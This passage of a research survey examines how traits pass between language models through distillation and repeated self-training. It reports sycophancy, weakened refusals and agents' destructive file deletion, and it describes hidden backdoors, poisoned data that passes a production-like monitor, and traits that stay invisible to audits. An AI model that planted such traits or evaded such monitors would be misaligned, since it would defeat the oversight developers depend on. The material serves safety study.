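The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues supported the original claim on Qwen, but Gemma-3-4B showed a smaller effect and Ministral-8B almost none. Chess moves carried preferences less well than numbers did. On Qwen, however, students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did. Nief and colleagues found no effect on Llama-3.1.

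Data can carry a trait even when a student trained on it doesn't acquire that trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would make a given set of number sequences most probable. On Qwen, their method recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 trials, and it also worked on data from which the matching student hadn't learned the animal preference. When they trained only the student's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the numbers the network processes, some models that had seemed immune acquired the preference. Someone later in a distillation chain who trains on the same data by another method could therefore produce a model with a trait that earlier models never showed.

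A student may also acquire a trait related to its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that a teacher told to love emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher trait and training set-up, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait could miss much of what the student acquired, so safety tests on a student need to cover more than its teacher's known faults.

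### How much weakened safety reaches the student

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's lost safety its student inherits. They subtracted increasing amounts of the refusal direction from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had these weakened teachers answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained the unweakened models on the answers with LoRA. Attack success rates on 100 harmful requests were:

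| Amount subtracted | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The *transfer ratio* is the student's increase over the control student divided by the teacher's increase over its unweakened self:

$$\tau=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{student}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{weakened teacher}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{original teacher}}}$$

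The figure for Qwen rose from 0.32 to 0.61 down the table. The figure for Llama stayed near zero until the teacher had lost almost all its refusals, then reached 0.25 and 0.32. The last Llama figure is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's test answers were degenerate.

The carrier data was ordinary prose, so a more compliant tone in the answers may account for part of the effect. Konig and colleagues also did not steer a teacher along a random direction, which would have shown whether any disturbance of this size has the same result. Ordinary fine-tuning damage was not the main cause, because the control students trained on answers to the same prompts and stayed at 2% and 6%.

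All the ratios that Konig and colleagues could measure reliably are below 1, so the damage should shrink in a restarted chain. If Qwen's highest ratio of 0.61 applied at every step, an excess of 54 points in the first student would fall to 33 in the second and 20 in the third. The damage should shrink even faster in Llama, since a teacher with an attack success rate of 45% produced a student with a rate of only 5%. But Konig and colleagues ran only one round, and a student weakened by training may not transmit its faults as a steered teacher does. In a continued chain, the next student would start with the damaged weights.

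### Destructive habits in agents

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) examines transfer in AI agents, which choose actions as well as words. The researchers trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for tasks that didn't require deletion, such as reading files or generating reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained students on the rest. They then tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which both destructive and reversible actions were available.

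The students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The three training runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so the average is a rough guide. Some of the increase did not come from the teacher's habit, because students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks also reached 16.4%. The short plans probably taught them to commit to an action immediately instead of investigating.

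To separate the two causes, Dang and colleagues let agents look around before acting and carried out their actions in a simulated environment. The students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for students of a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible tools. Most of the students still obeyed explicit instructions not to delete.

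Llama's habit also appeared to transfer to Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5% in the test without investigation. But the rate fell to 3.6% in one of its three runs, so this is weak evidence of transfer between model families.

The filter itself may have passed information to the students. It removed 39% to 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the destructive teacher's students trained on an unusual selection of tasks. An AI auditor that read the remaining plans one by one flagged only one in 1,200, and removing it did not reduce the transfer. But reading plans individually can't show which kinds of plans the filter removed. Selection can't fully explain the transfer, because the effect persisted in larger models whose plans mostly passed the filter.

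Other complex traits can pass as well. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent environment both transferred, but the results depended heavily on the exact set-up. Dang and colleagues tried to pass on a habit that appeared only after a trigger phrase, but it did not transfer, possibly because the teacher had learned it weakly.

### Whether good traits pass as readily

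The theorem and the steering-vector account apply to good traits as well as bad ones. If a safe teacher and its student share their starting weights, the teacher's safe behavior should also be able to pass through unrelated text. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could hardly benefit from this, because their starting weights came from other model families.

The evidence that good traits pass this way is weaker. The students in *Beyond Owls* became better at counting letters, so useful abilities can pass. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions, and its students chose them on 82.7% of a separate set of tasks, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But the researchers did not filter reversible actions out of the training plans, so the students may have copied them. The separate tasks also required deletion, so the students' caution led them to the wrong action.

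In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teachers misaligned by training them on bad advice or similar narrow data, then distilled them into students on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned even with on-policy distillation, where they never trained on text the teacher had written. The effect was stronger than with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. An aligned teacher also restored alignment in a misaligned student.

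However, the misaligned student had been aligned before, and restoring alignment may be easier than instilling it. A stronger test would distil a safe model into one from the same family that had never had safety training, using only unrelated text. Konig and colleagues could also have reversed their experiment by strengthening a teacher's refusals and checking for improvement in a student that refused too little.

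Good traits have an advantage in practice because developers filter out harmful text and keep examples of good conduct. A good trait can therefore pass through those examples as well as through unrelated data, while a bad trait can pass only through data that the filter misses.

### Harmful data that passes a screen

Filters can also fail against someone deliberately trying to beat them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data meant to make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Most outsiders could not practise against a developer's monitor this way, and monitoring is only one of Anthropic's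 defences. Still, the result shows that training on text that looks harmless to a capable monitor can make a model misaligned.

An accurate assessment of one dataset may not hold once a developer combines it with another. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned data has little effect by itself but creates a backdoor when mixed with clean data of the same kind. In a harmless demonstration, a student trained on number lists from a German-speaking teacher kept answering in English. After training on the same lists mixed with ordinary ones, it replied in German to most prompts that contained a particular name, and in English otherwise.

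Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples supply a contrast. When every example contains the cue, the data gives the model no basis for connecting the trait with it. Once similar examples without the cue lack the trait, the cue becomes the best predictor of the trait. A developer could therefore train a model on an inherited dataset alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding clean data. The backdoor would appear only in tests that happen to include the cue.

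## Ten generations trained on number sequences

Konig and colleagues ran a single round of distillation and left open whether its effects build up over several rounds. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten rounds. They gave three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for owls and used each as the first teacher in a restarted chain, where every student began as a fresh copy of the original model and trained only on number sequences written by its predecessor. The preference could therefore reach the tenth generation only if subliminal learning passed it on in every round.

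The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning the model on 90 examples that paired open questions, such as "What's on your mind?", with answers about owls. The three teachers then named owls in every answer to the test questions about animals, and in 89 of 90 answers to prompts unrelated to favourite animals, such as sums and capital cities. An ordinary preference would start out much weaker and might not last as long.

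Each teacher then continued 30,000 random number sequences. A filter kept only replies made of digits, spaces, commas, full stops and hyphens, and the first student trained on all the replies that passed. That student wrote 30,000 continuations for the second, and so on to the tenth. All training used rank-16 LoRA on the attention weights only.

### Counting owls and measuring displacement

Vo and colleagues tested every generation in two ways. The simpler test counted answers that contained "owl", "owls" or "owlet". Each student answered 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal, three times each. The original model answered each question 15 times and never mentioned an owl in its 300 answers. To check that a mention meant a preference, a human rater and a panel of seven language models judged 340 answers. The human agreed with the keyword count on all of them, and a majority of the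 panel agreed on 339.

The other test is a probe of the model's activations. Owl training had shifted each teacher's activations away from those of the original model. For teacher $T_r$, the average shift at a given layer is

$$\mathbf d_r=\operatorname{mean}_q\big[\mathbf h(T_r,q)-\mathbf h(B,q)\big]$$

where $\mathbf h(M,q)$ is the activation of model $M$ at the last token of question $q$, and $B$ is the original model. To score chain $r$, Vo and colleagues add up the shifts of the *other* two teachers and scale the sum to length 1. A model's score is the distance it has moved from the original along that direction:

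$$\hat{\mathbf v}_r=\frac{\sum_{s\neq r}\mathbf d_s}{\big\|\sum_{s\neq r}\mathbf d_s\big\|},\qquad \pi(M,q)=\hat{\mathbf v}_r^{\top}\big[\mathbf h(M,q)-\mathbf h(B,q)\big]$$

Leaving out the chain's own teacher keeps that teacher's quirks from affecting the direction. Dividing a student's score by its teacher's score gives the share of the teacher's shift that remains in the student. The direction captures whatever the owl training changed on average, which may include style as well as a liking for owls.

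### A large loss, then small ones

| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl mentions, teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Owl mentions, generation 1 | 53.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Owl mentions, generation 10 | 20.0% | 18.3% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Probe, generation 1 (share of teacher's score) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Probe, generation 10 (share of teacher's score) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.575 |

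The probe figures come from layer 24 of 28. After ten rounds of training on numbers, about one in five answers still mentioned an owl.

The share of answers mentioning owls fell 44 percentage points in the first round and another 34 over the next nine combined. If every round had kept 55.6% of the mentions, as the first did, only about 0.3% of answers would have mentioned owls by generation ten. The first round was a poor guide to the later ones because its teacher had learned from text about owls, while every later model learned from numbers and taught with numbers.

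The transfer ratios that Konig and colleagues measured also come from a first round. If later rounds lose less than the first, as they did here, the previous section's projection from those ratios is too optimistic.

The losses also shrank among the later rounds. Between generations 1 and 5, the average round kept 86% of the owl mentions and 95.5% of the probe score. Between generations 5 and 10, it kept 93% and 98.5%. Vo and colleagues found that a power law describes the probe scores closely:

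$$\pi_k\propto k^{-0.11}$$

where $k$ is the generation. Going from generation $k$ to $k+1$ then keeps a share $(1+1/k)^{-0.11}$ of the score. The loss is about 7% from generation 1 to 2 but only about 1% from 9 to 10, and every doubling of the chain's length costs 7%. When they fitted the curve to the first seven generations alone, it predicted the next three to within 0.002.

The table below compares this curve with the simplest expectation, a constant share lost per round. That share is just under 3%, the average loss per round between generations 1 and 10.

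| Generation | Power law | Constant share lost per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

If the power law holds, a chain as deep as the longest model families on Hugging Face would keep most of what it had at generation ten. But nobody has run such a chain, and ten generations are weak evidence for what would happen over a hundred.

Owl mentions are noisier than probe scores, and their long-run course is less clear. Vo and colleagues fitted one curve that falls steadily towards zero and another that levels off at 23%. The second fitted somewhat better. However, each generation's result depends on the one before it, so the ten points are not independent evidence, and Vo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether owl mentions are slowly falling to zero or levelling off. A longer experiment could, because by generation 20 the first curve predicts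 owls in about 9% of answers, less than half of what the second predicts.

The theorem on subliminal learning doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't say how much of the teacher's shift the student keeps.

### The chain that died out

Vo and colleagues made eight owl teachers with the same recipe but different random seeds. All eight named owls in every test answer, but the share of their number replies that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The teacher with the lowest share answered most requests for numbers with text, so its first student had only 444 training examples. The trait did not pass to that student, which mentioned owls in 2 of 60 answers to an earlier set of questions, compared with 6 of 240 for the original model.

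The shortage of data is probably the reason. When Vo and colleagues cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, owl mentions in its student fell from 36.7% to 3.9%, which is not clearly different from the original model's rate. A developer with such a teacher could generate more replies, which might make the chain last.

A stronger trait can be harder to pass on. In one variant, Vo and colleagues trained a teacher with LoRA at rank 64, and it put owls into 83% of a sample of its number replies. The filter removed most of its data, and the student trained on the rest mentioned an owl in 1 of 60 answers. A student trained on the same number of examples from one of the main teachers mentioned owls 15% of the time, so the smaller amount of data doesn't fully explain the result. Perhaps the trait was least active in the replies that passed the filter.

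Of the three main chains, Vo and colleagues fixed the seed of one in advance and chose the other two because much of their teachers' data passed the filter. The decay rates therefore describe chains that had already got through the riskiest step. Two of the eight teachers lost more than 97% of their data, so a chain that began with a randomly chosen teacher could have ended immediately.

The results also come from one harmless trait in one 7-billion-parameter model trained only with LoRA, and the effect may depend on LoRA. Vo and colleagues tested only restarted chains. In a continued chain, the shift in the weights could build up. Traits also rarely grew in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), where the training data showed them openly.

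### Silence without the system prompt

Vo and colleagues ran all the training and the tests above with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen and as a helpful assistant. They then repeated the tests with an empty system prompt and with one that identified the model as ChatGPT.

| System prompt during the test | Teachers: owl mentions | Generation 10: owl mentions | Generation 10: probe score relative to default |
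|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 180 of 180 | 38 of 180 | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 175 of 180 | 3 of 180 | 67% |
| Empty | 144 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 30% |

With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their probe scores stayed positive on all 20 questions and at all 28 layers. The keyword count still worked in this setting, because the teachers mentioned owls in 80% of their answers.

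The likely reason is that every student learned its preference with the default prompt present, so showing the preference came to depend on that prompt. The wolf experiment by Nief and colleagues found the same dependence with a different prompt. Students trained under a ChatGPT prompt, with LoRA at rank 8, talked about wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's default. Whether a trait appears therefore depends on whether the training and testing prompts match, not on the default prompt in particular. Vo and colleagues also cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which traits transferred with no system prompt in either training or testing.

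Without the Qwen prompt, the internal shift seems to be weaker but still able to produce the student's preference. Nief and colleagues copied the outputs of some early layers from a student running under the Qwen prompt into an untrained model running under the ChatGPT prompt, and the untrained model then showed the same preference.

In a similar test, Vo and colleagues steered the original model. They measured how each tenth-generation student's activations differed, on average, from the original model's, and added that difference to the original model at layer 26 as it wrote. With an empty system prompt, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, although the students themselves mentioned none. With the default prompt, it mentioned owls in 21.1%. At the same steering strength, differences taken from the chain that died out produced no mentions of owls, and neither did differences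 from a control chain whose first model had no owl training.

So the students still contained something that could produce the preference. But the steering was strong. The added vector was almost as long as the average activation at that layer, and at half that strength, owls appeared in at most 8% of answers. Vo and colleagues measured the students' difference under the default prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the smaller shift under the empty prompt is about owls.

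In the chain that died out, students had probe scores of 25 to 31 under the default prompt, about the same as the silent students' scores of 26 to 31 under the empty prompt. Yet adding the dead chain's students' difference to the original model produced no owls, so a positive score is weak evidence of a usable preference. The probe separates the two groups better when both are tested under the empty prompt, where the dead chain's scores were close to zero.

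Most of these results can be explained if, without the familiar prompt, the shift is too small to change the model's choice of animal. Restoring the default prompt makes the model choose owls again in a fifth of its answers. This is the clearest evidence that the trait persists, and it doesn't require a probe.

### What an audit could miss

An auditor who tested these students only with an empty system prompt would have found no sign of the inherited trait, even though the students regularly mentioned owls under the default prompt. Developers often replace a model's system prompt with their own, so an inherited trait could show up in some products but not others.

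Harmful traits can also go undetected in this way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. They also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct. These models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when the prompt resembled the code data.

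Behavioural tests should therefore cover the contexts used in a model's training, including its original system prompt. The developer of a model several steps down a chain may not know what those contexts were.

Examining the model's internals could help, but the probe Vo and colleagues used requires the teacher models. They also tried a direction built from the original model alone, by contrasting questions about owls with neutral ones, but by generation ten, two of the three chains no longer showed a clear shift along it. As a check, they built a control direction from two sets of questions about dolphins, which should have been unrelated to the trait, and the students scored positive on that too.

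*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that needs neither the teacher nor the training data. It gives each candidate word $w$ a score,

$$s(w)=\sum_m\big\|\hat{\boldsymbol\tau}_w^{\top}\,\Delta W_m\big\|^2$$

where $\Delta W_m$ is the change that LoRA made to weight matrix $m$, and $\hat{\boldsymbol\tau}_w$ is the direction that represents the word in the original model. A high score means that training changed the weights in a way that can push activations along that word's direction. Among 12,688 English words, the hidden trait came first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. Ranking 30 possible answers by how much their probability had risen was much less reliable.

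A model's activations can also reveal a trait when the model reads unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of a fine-tuned model and its original on the first few words of random web pages, then translates the difference into likely words. For a model trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving model, those words included "cat" and "kitty". However, mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed such traces, and developers often do this.

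These two methods worked on models one generation from their teacher. The owl direction built from the original model had faded by generation ten, so word-based methods might also fail by then.

Another way to detect the trait is to examine the training data. Hu and colleagues did this by searching for a system prompt that explains a dataset. Their method also worked when they diluted the number sequences with unrelated data, and it identified the trait whenever the mixture still changed a student's behaviour.

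Madl (2026) warns against relying on any single method in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. A preference for a particular name can pass through the way the model's output layer ties related words together, and an auditor can catch it after training by scanning for words with an unusual rise in probability. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, passed mainly through the rest of the network. Students acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy even though Madl had excluded the words that mark agreement and correction from the training loss, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it. Unsafe conduct is probably more like sycophancy than a fondness for one word, so methods that detect a preference for owls or cats may not detect unsafe conduct.

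It is also unknown whether a model that never shows a trait can still pass it on. Vo and colleagues propose continuing a chain after the keyword count reaches zero. If later students regained the preference, a clean behavioural test would not guarantee that a model is a safe teacher.

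## Seven traits over repeated training on a model's own outputs

In the owl chains, the training data never mentioned the trait. In most real chains, the training text shows the model's habits openly, and a student could exaggerate the habits it copies. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, by Zephaniah Roe, Jack Sanderson and colleagues, tests whether students do this.

An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Rounding 3.7 gives 4, and rounding again gives 4. In a chain of models, each trained on its predecessor's outputs, this would mean that the first model's trait neither grows nor fades. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since many of the traits did fade.

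Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits: hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, a mystical and effusive tone they call "bliss", and misalignment, which in the chat experiments meant reckless financial advice. The training examples were extreme. In one sycophantic example, a user plans to replace all their books with rocks, and the assistant calls this "a genius move".

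### Three training loops

```
1. SFT on chat responses (restarted chain)
   first model = original weights + SFT on seed conversations
   repeat:
     the latest model answers n everyday questions
     next model = original weights + SFT on those answers

2. SFT on free documents (restarted chain)
   first model = original weights + SFT on seed documents
   repeat:
     the latest model continues n opening phrases into documents
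     next model = original weights + SFT on those documents

3. DPO (continued chain)
   first model = original weights + DPO
     (preferred: seed responses; rejected: original model's responses)
   repeat:
     the latest model answers n everyday questions    -> preferred
     the original model answers the same questions    -> rejected
     next model = latest model's weights + DPO on these pairs
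```

The chat questions asked for advice on work, health and personal decisions, so most of the traits could appear in the answers. The document loop simulates, at small scale, pretraining on a web that earlier models helped to write. The DPO loop represents a company that repeatedly updates a deployed model on feedback from users who have come to like its latest style.

After each cycle, the model answered 12 questions chosen for the trait, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. If $s(M_j)$ is the trait score of the model after cycle $j$ and $M_{\text{seed}}$ is the first model, a run counts as amplification when

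$$\max_{j\ge 4}\big[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\big]\ \ge\ 15$$

Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the judge's scores. Because the rule takes the highest score from cycle 4 on, a chain can qualify with only a temporary spike. A chain whose first model scores above 85 can never qualify.

### Copying rarely strengthens a trait

In the two SFT loops, traits mostly decayed or stayed level. Bliss persisted best when each generation trained on plenty of data. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, its score stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles. Of the 270 document runs, 12 amplified a trait: bliss in five, pessimism about Nvidia in five and misalignment in two.

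Traits grew most clearly with very small datasets, and slight changes stopped the growth. Superstitious optimism grew in Qwen3-4B when the first model had trained on 24 seed examples and each later model on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. In the document loop, misalignment and bliss grew in Qwen3-32B with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or decayed with 50.

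Chance probably accounts for much of this. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, compared with under two points in a sample of 1,000. The next model learns from that sample, so a trait can drift up or down much more when samples are small.

Roe and colleagues repeated the SFT chat runs that had amplified, using new random seeds, to see how much the amplification depended on chance. They did this once with the same first model and once with a retrained one. The table shows how many repeats amplified again.

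| Trait | Same first model | Retrained first model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued chain | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The right-hand column makes amplification look more fragile than it is. Roe and colleagues used the smallest number of seed examples that would instil each trait to a chosen degree, and for hopelessness, only about four examples separated a faint trait from a strong one. A first model retrained on so few examples often failed to pick up the trait, which left nothing to amplify. In the left-hand column, which is the fairer test, hopelessness grew again in most repeats, so something about those particular first models favoured growth.

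Reusing a random seed when generating text can also distort a chain. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, ran restarted chains in which every prompt in a batch shared one random seed. When they reused that seed in every generation, the share of distinct four-word phrases in one model's output fell from 0.98 to 0.15 within three generations. When they changed the seed each generation, the share was still about 0.95. With a reused seed, the random draws favor the same phrases in every generation, and training reinforces them each time. Nothing indicates that this happened in the experiments on the seven traits, but a trend along a single chain could have this cause.

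### Repeated preference does strengthen traits

In the DPO loop on Qwen3-4B, superstitious optimism grew in every run with 80 or more response pairs per cycle, and in some runs it became extreme. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, and misalignment very little. Growth occurred across a wide range of settings, whereas in the SFT loops it depended on a few settings.

The early models in these chains scored close to the original, so a developer who tested only the first one or two would have seen little cause for concern. Growth also continued when the rejected responses came from the model two cycles back instead of the original. The preferred responses then differed only slightly from the rejected ones, but training still pushed the model in the direction of that difference.

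Restarting each cycle from the original weights nearly always prevented the growth. Among the restarted DPO runs, the only exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

Continuing from the latest weights isn't enough to cause growth. Roe and colleagues also ran SFT as a continued chain, which made little difference for hopelessness, as the table shows. A continued document chain on Qwen3-4B produced no significant amplification. Reliable growth required both preference training and continuing from the latest weights.

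### Why preference pushes and copying does not

A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, makes the difference precise. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply it to language models. For a trait that a reader can judge from the text alone, the change in its average level $T$ over one training step is

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

where $s$ is the amount of the trait in a response and $\omega$ is the response's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is taken over responses from the model before the step. The trait grows if training favours responses that have more of it, even when nobody intended to reward the trait.

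When a model trains on a fair sample of its own answers, responses with the trait have no advantage over the rest, so the covariance is about zero. A restarted student does slightly worse because it has to learn the trait again and usually learns it incompletely. The trait therefore either persists or decays. In the DPO loop, training favors the latest model's responses over the original's, and the trait is one of the differences between them, so the covariance is positive in every cycle.

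A trait can grow even when the training doesn't directly reward it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a user's suggested answer, but only correct answers were rewarded. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Agreeing with the user had often coincided with being right, so it grew along with correctness. The covariance between agreement and reward, measured at each step, closely tracked this growth.

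Restarting helps because it keeps gains from adding up across cycles. For example, if one round of preference training raises a trait's score by 8 points, a continued chain is up 8 points after the first cycle, 16 after the second and 24 after the third, while a restarted chain is up about 8 points after each cycle.

This protection probably depends on each round being short. If DPO ran until its loss could fall no further, with unlimited data, the new model would give each response $y$ a probability of

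$$\pi_j(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model, $\pi_{j-1}$ is the latest one, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is whichever of the two the cycle starts from, and $\beta$ is the constant in the DPO loss. Measured as a log-ratio of probabilities, each cycle multiplies the distance from the original by $1+1/\beta$ in a continued chain and by $1/\beta$ in a restarted one. With $\beta=0.1$, those factors are 11 and 10, so both chains would run away. The experiments stayed far from this limit, with at most 160 pairs per cycle in the main runs, a single pass through them and a low learning rate. A developer who trains much longer in each round shouldn't assume that restarting will work as well.

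Selection can also amplify a trait without DPO. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which people pick their favourite among several outputs and the next model simply imitates the picks. If there are many candidates to choose from, one round changes the model's distribution $p_t$ to

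$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

where $r(x)$ measures how much people like output $x$. Suppose 10% of answers are flattering and people's taste gives flattering answers a weight $e^{r}$ that is 1.5 times that of plain ones. Each round then multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5, and after ten rounds about 87% of answers are flattering. Ferbach and colleagues assume that each model fits its data perfectly, in which case the starting weights don't matter and restarting would not help at all. They tested the theory on images and simple synthetic data, so it shows a possibility for language models rather than a measured rate.

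### Preference training outside the laboratory loop

Larger experiments support the idea that repetition matters. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) trained a Llama-3-8B model with DPO, using a reward model biased towards certain formats to judge its responses. Training in several rounds, each on fresh responses from the current model, increased the format bias more than a single round on a fixed dataset did. After the first 20,000 pairs, the model trained in rounds was already about as biased as one trained on a fixed set of 60,000 pairs.

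Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy the natural candidate for such a loop, since users may consistently prefer agreeable answers, but they didn't test it with DPO. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy grows when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring ones.

That condition often fails in practice, judging by *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. The preference stage raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and most of it was already present after SFT. The largest later increase was in Olmo 3, whose tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during the reinforcement learning that followed DPO. The paper studied pipelines with one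 preference stage, so its results don't show what effect a tenth would have.

### The price in coherence

Amplified models usually became worse at writing. In the SFT chat loop, the most superstitiously optimistic model eventually wrote little but lucky emojis, and the hopeless ones got stuck repeating apologies. In the document loop, the amplified misaligned model wrote short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues regard this trade-off as a natural safeguard, because nobody would want to deploy such a model or train on its output.

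The DPO chains partly avoided this. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high while the traits grew, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. Roe and colleagues also estimated how many plausible next tokens the models chose among. In the chains for superstitious optimism, that number rose at first, so the models were expressing the trait in more varied ways rather than repeating one phrase. It fell sharply only in the three runs where coherence collapsed.

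The experiments don't isolate the reason for DPO's advantage. Its loss penalizes departures from each cycle's starting weights, so a model that writes well tends to keep doing so. Roe and colleagues also ran DPO at a fifteenth of the peak learning rate they used for SFT, and that alone could have reduced the damage to the models.

The safeguard is weakest for traits that resemble ordinary politeness. When sycophancy did grow under SFT, the answers became formulaic but stayed fluent, and praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Developers would take much longer to notice that a model is too agreeable than that it writes only in emojis.

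### Political bias in GPT-2

An earlier experiment found that political bias grew without any preference training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 US news articles drawn equally from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of each article, the next generation was trained on those versions, and the process was repeated for ten generations. A classifier judged 46.8% of GPT-2's articles to be right-leaning before any fine-tuning and 53.7% after training on the balanced articles. The share peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off.

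Mixing 10% real articles into every round kept the text readable and brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% by generation 10. The same remedy failed in a second experiment that began with only centrist articles. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The real articles mixed in were also centrist, so they reinforced the slant.

Part of the disagreement with Roe and colleagues is a matter of definition. The right-leaning share rose by 13.9 points after generation 0, which would fall just short of a 15-point threshold, and the centrist share rose by 15.3, which would just pass. (The scales differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

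Wang and colleagues generated text from GPT-2 by always taking the most probable next token, which probably contributed as well. If a model gives a right-leaning phrase a slightly higher probability than the alternatives at some point, this method produces that phrase every time, and the next model is trained on text that exaggerates the lean. The training text is then no longer a fair sample of what the previous model would produce, so the covariance in the Price equation need not be zero.

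GPT-2 also already had its slant, whereas Roe and colleagues implanted traits that their models mostly lacked. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the theory of iterated learning to language models. According to the theory, a chain of learners drifts towards whatever each learner favours from the start, which would strengthen an existing slant and weaken an implanted one. The theory applies most directly when each generation starts from the original weights, and Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether theirs did.

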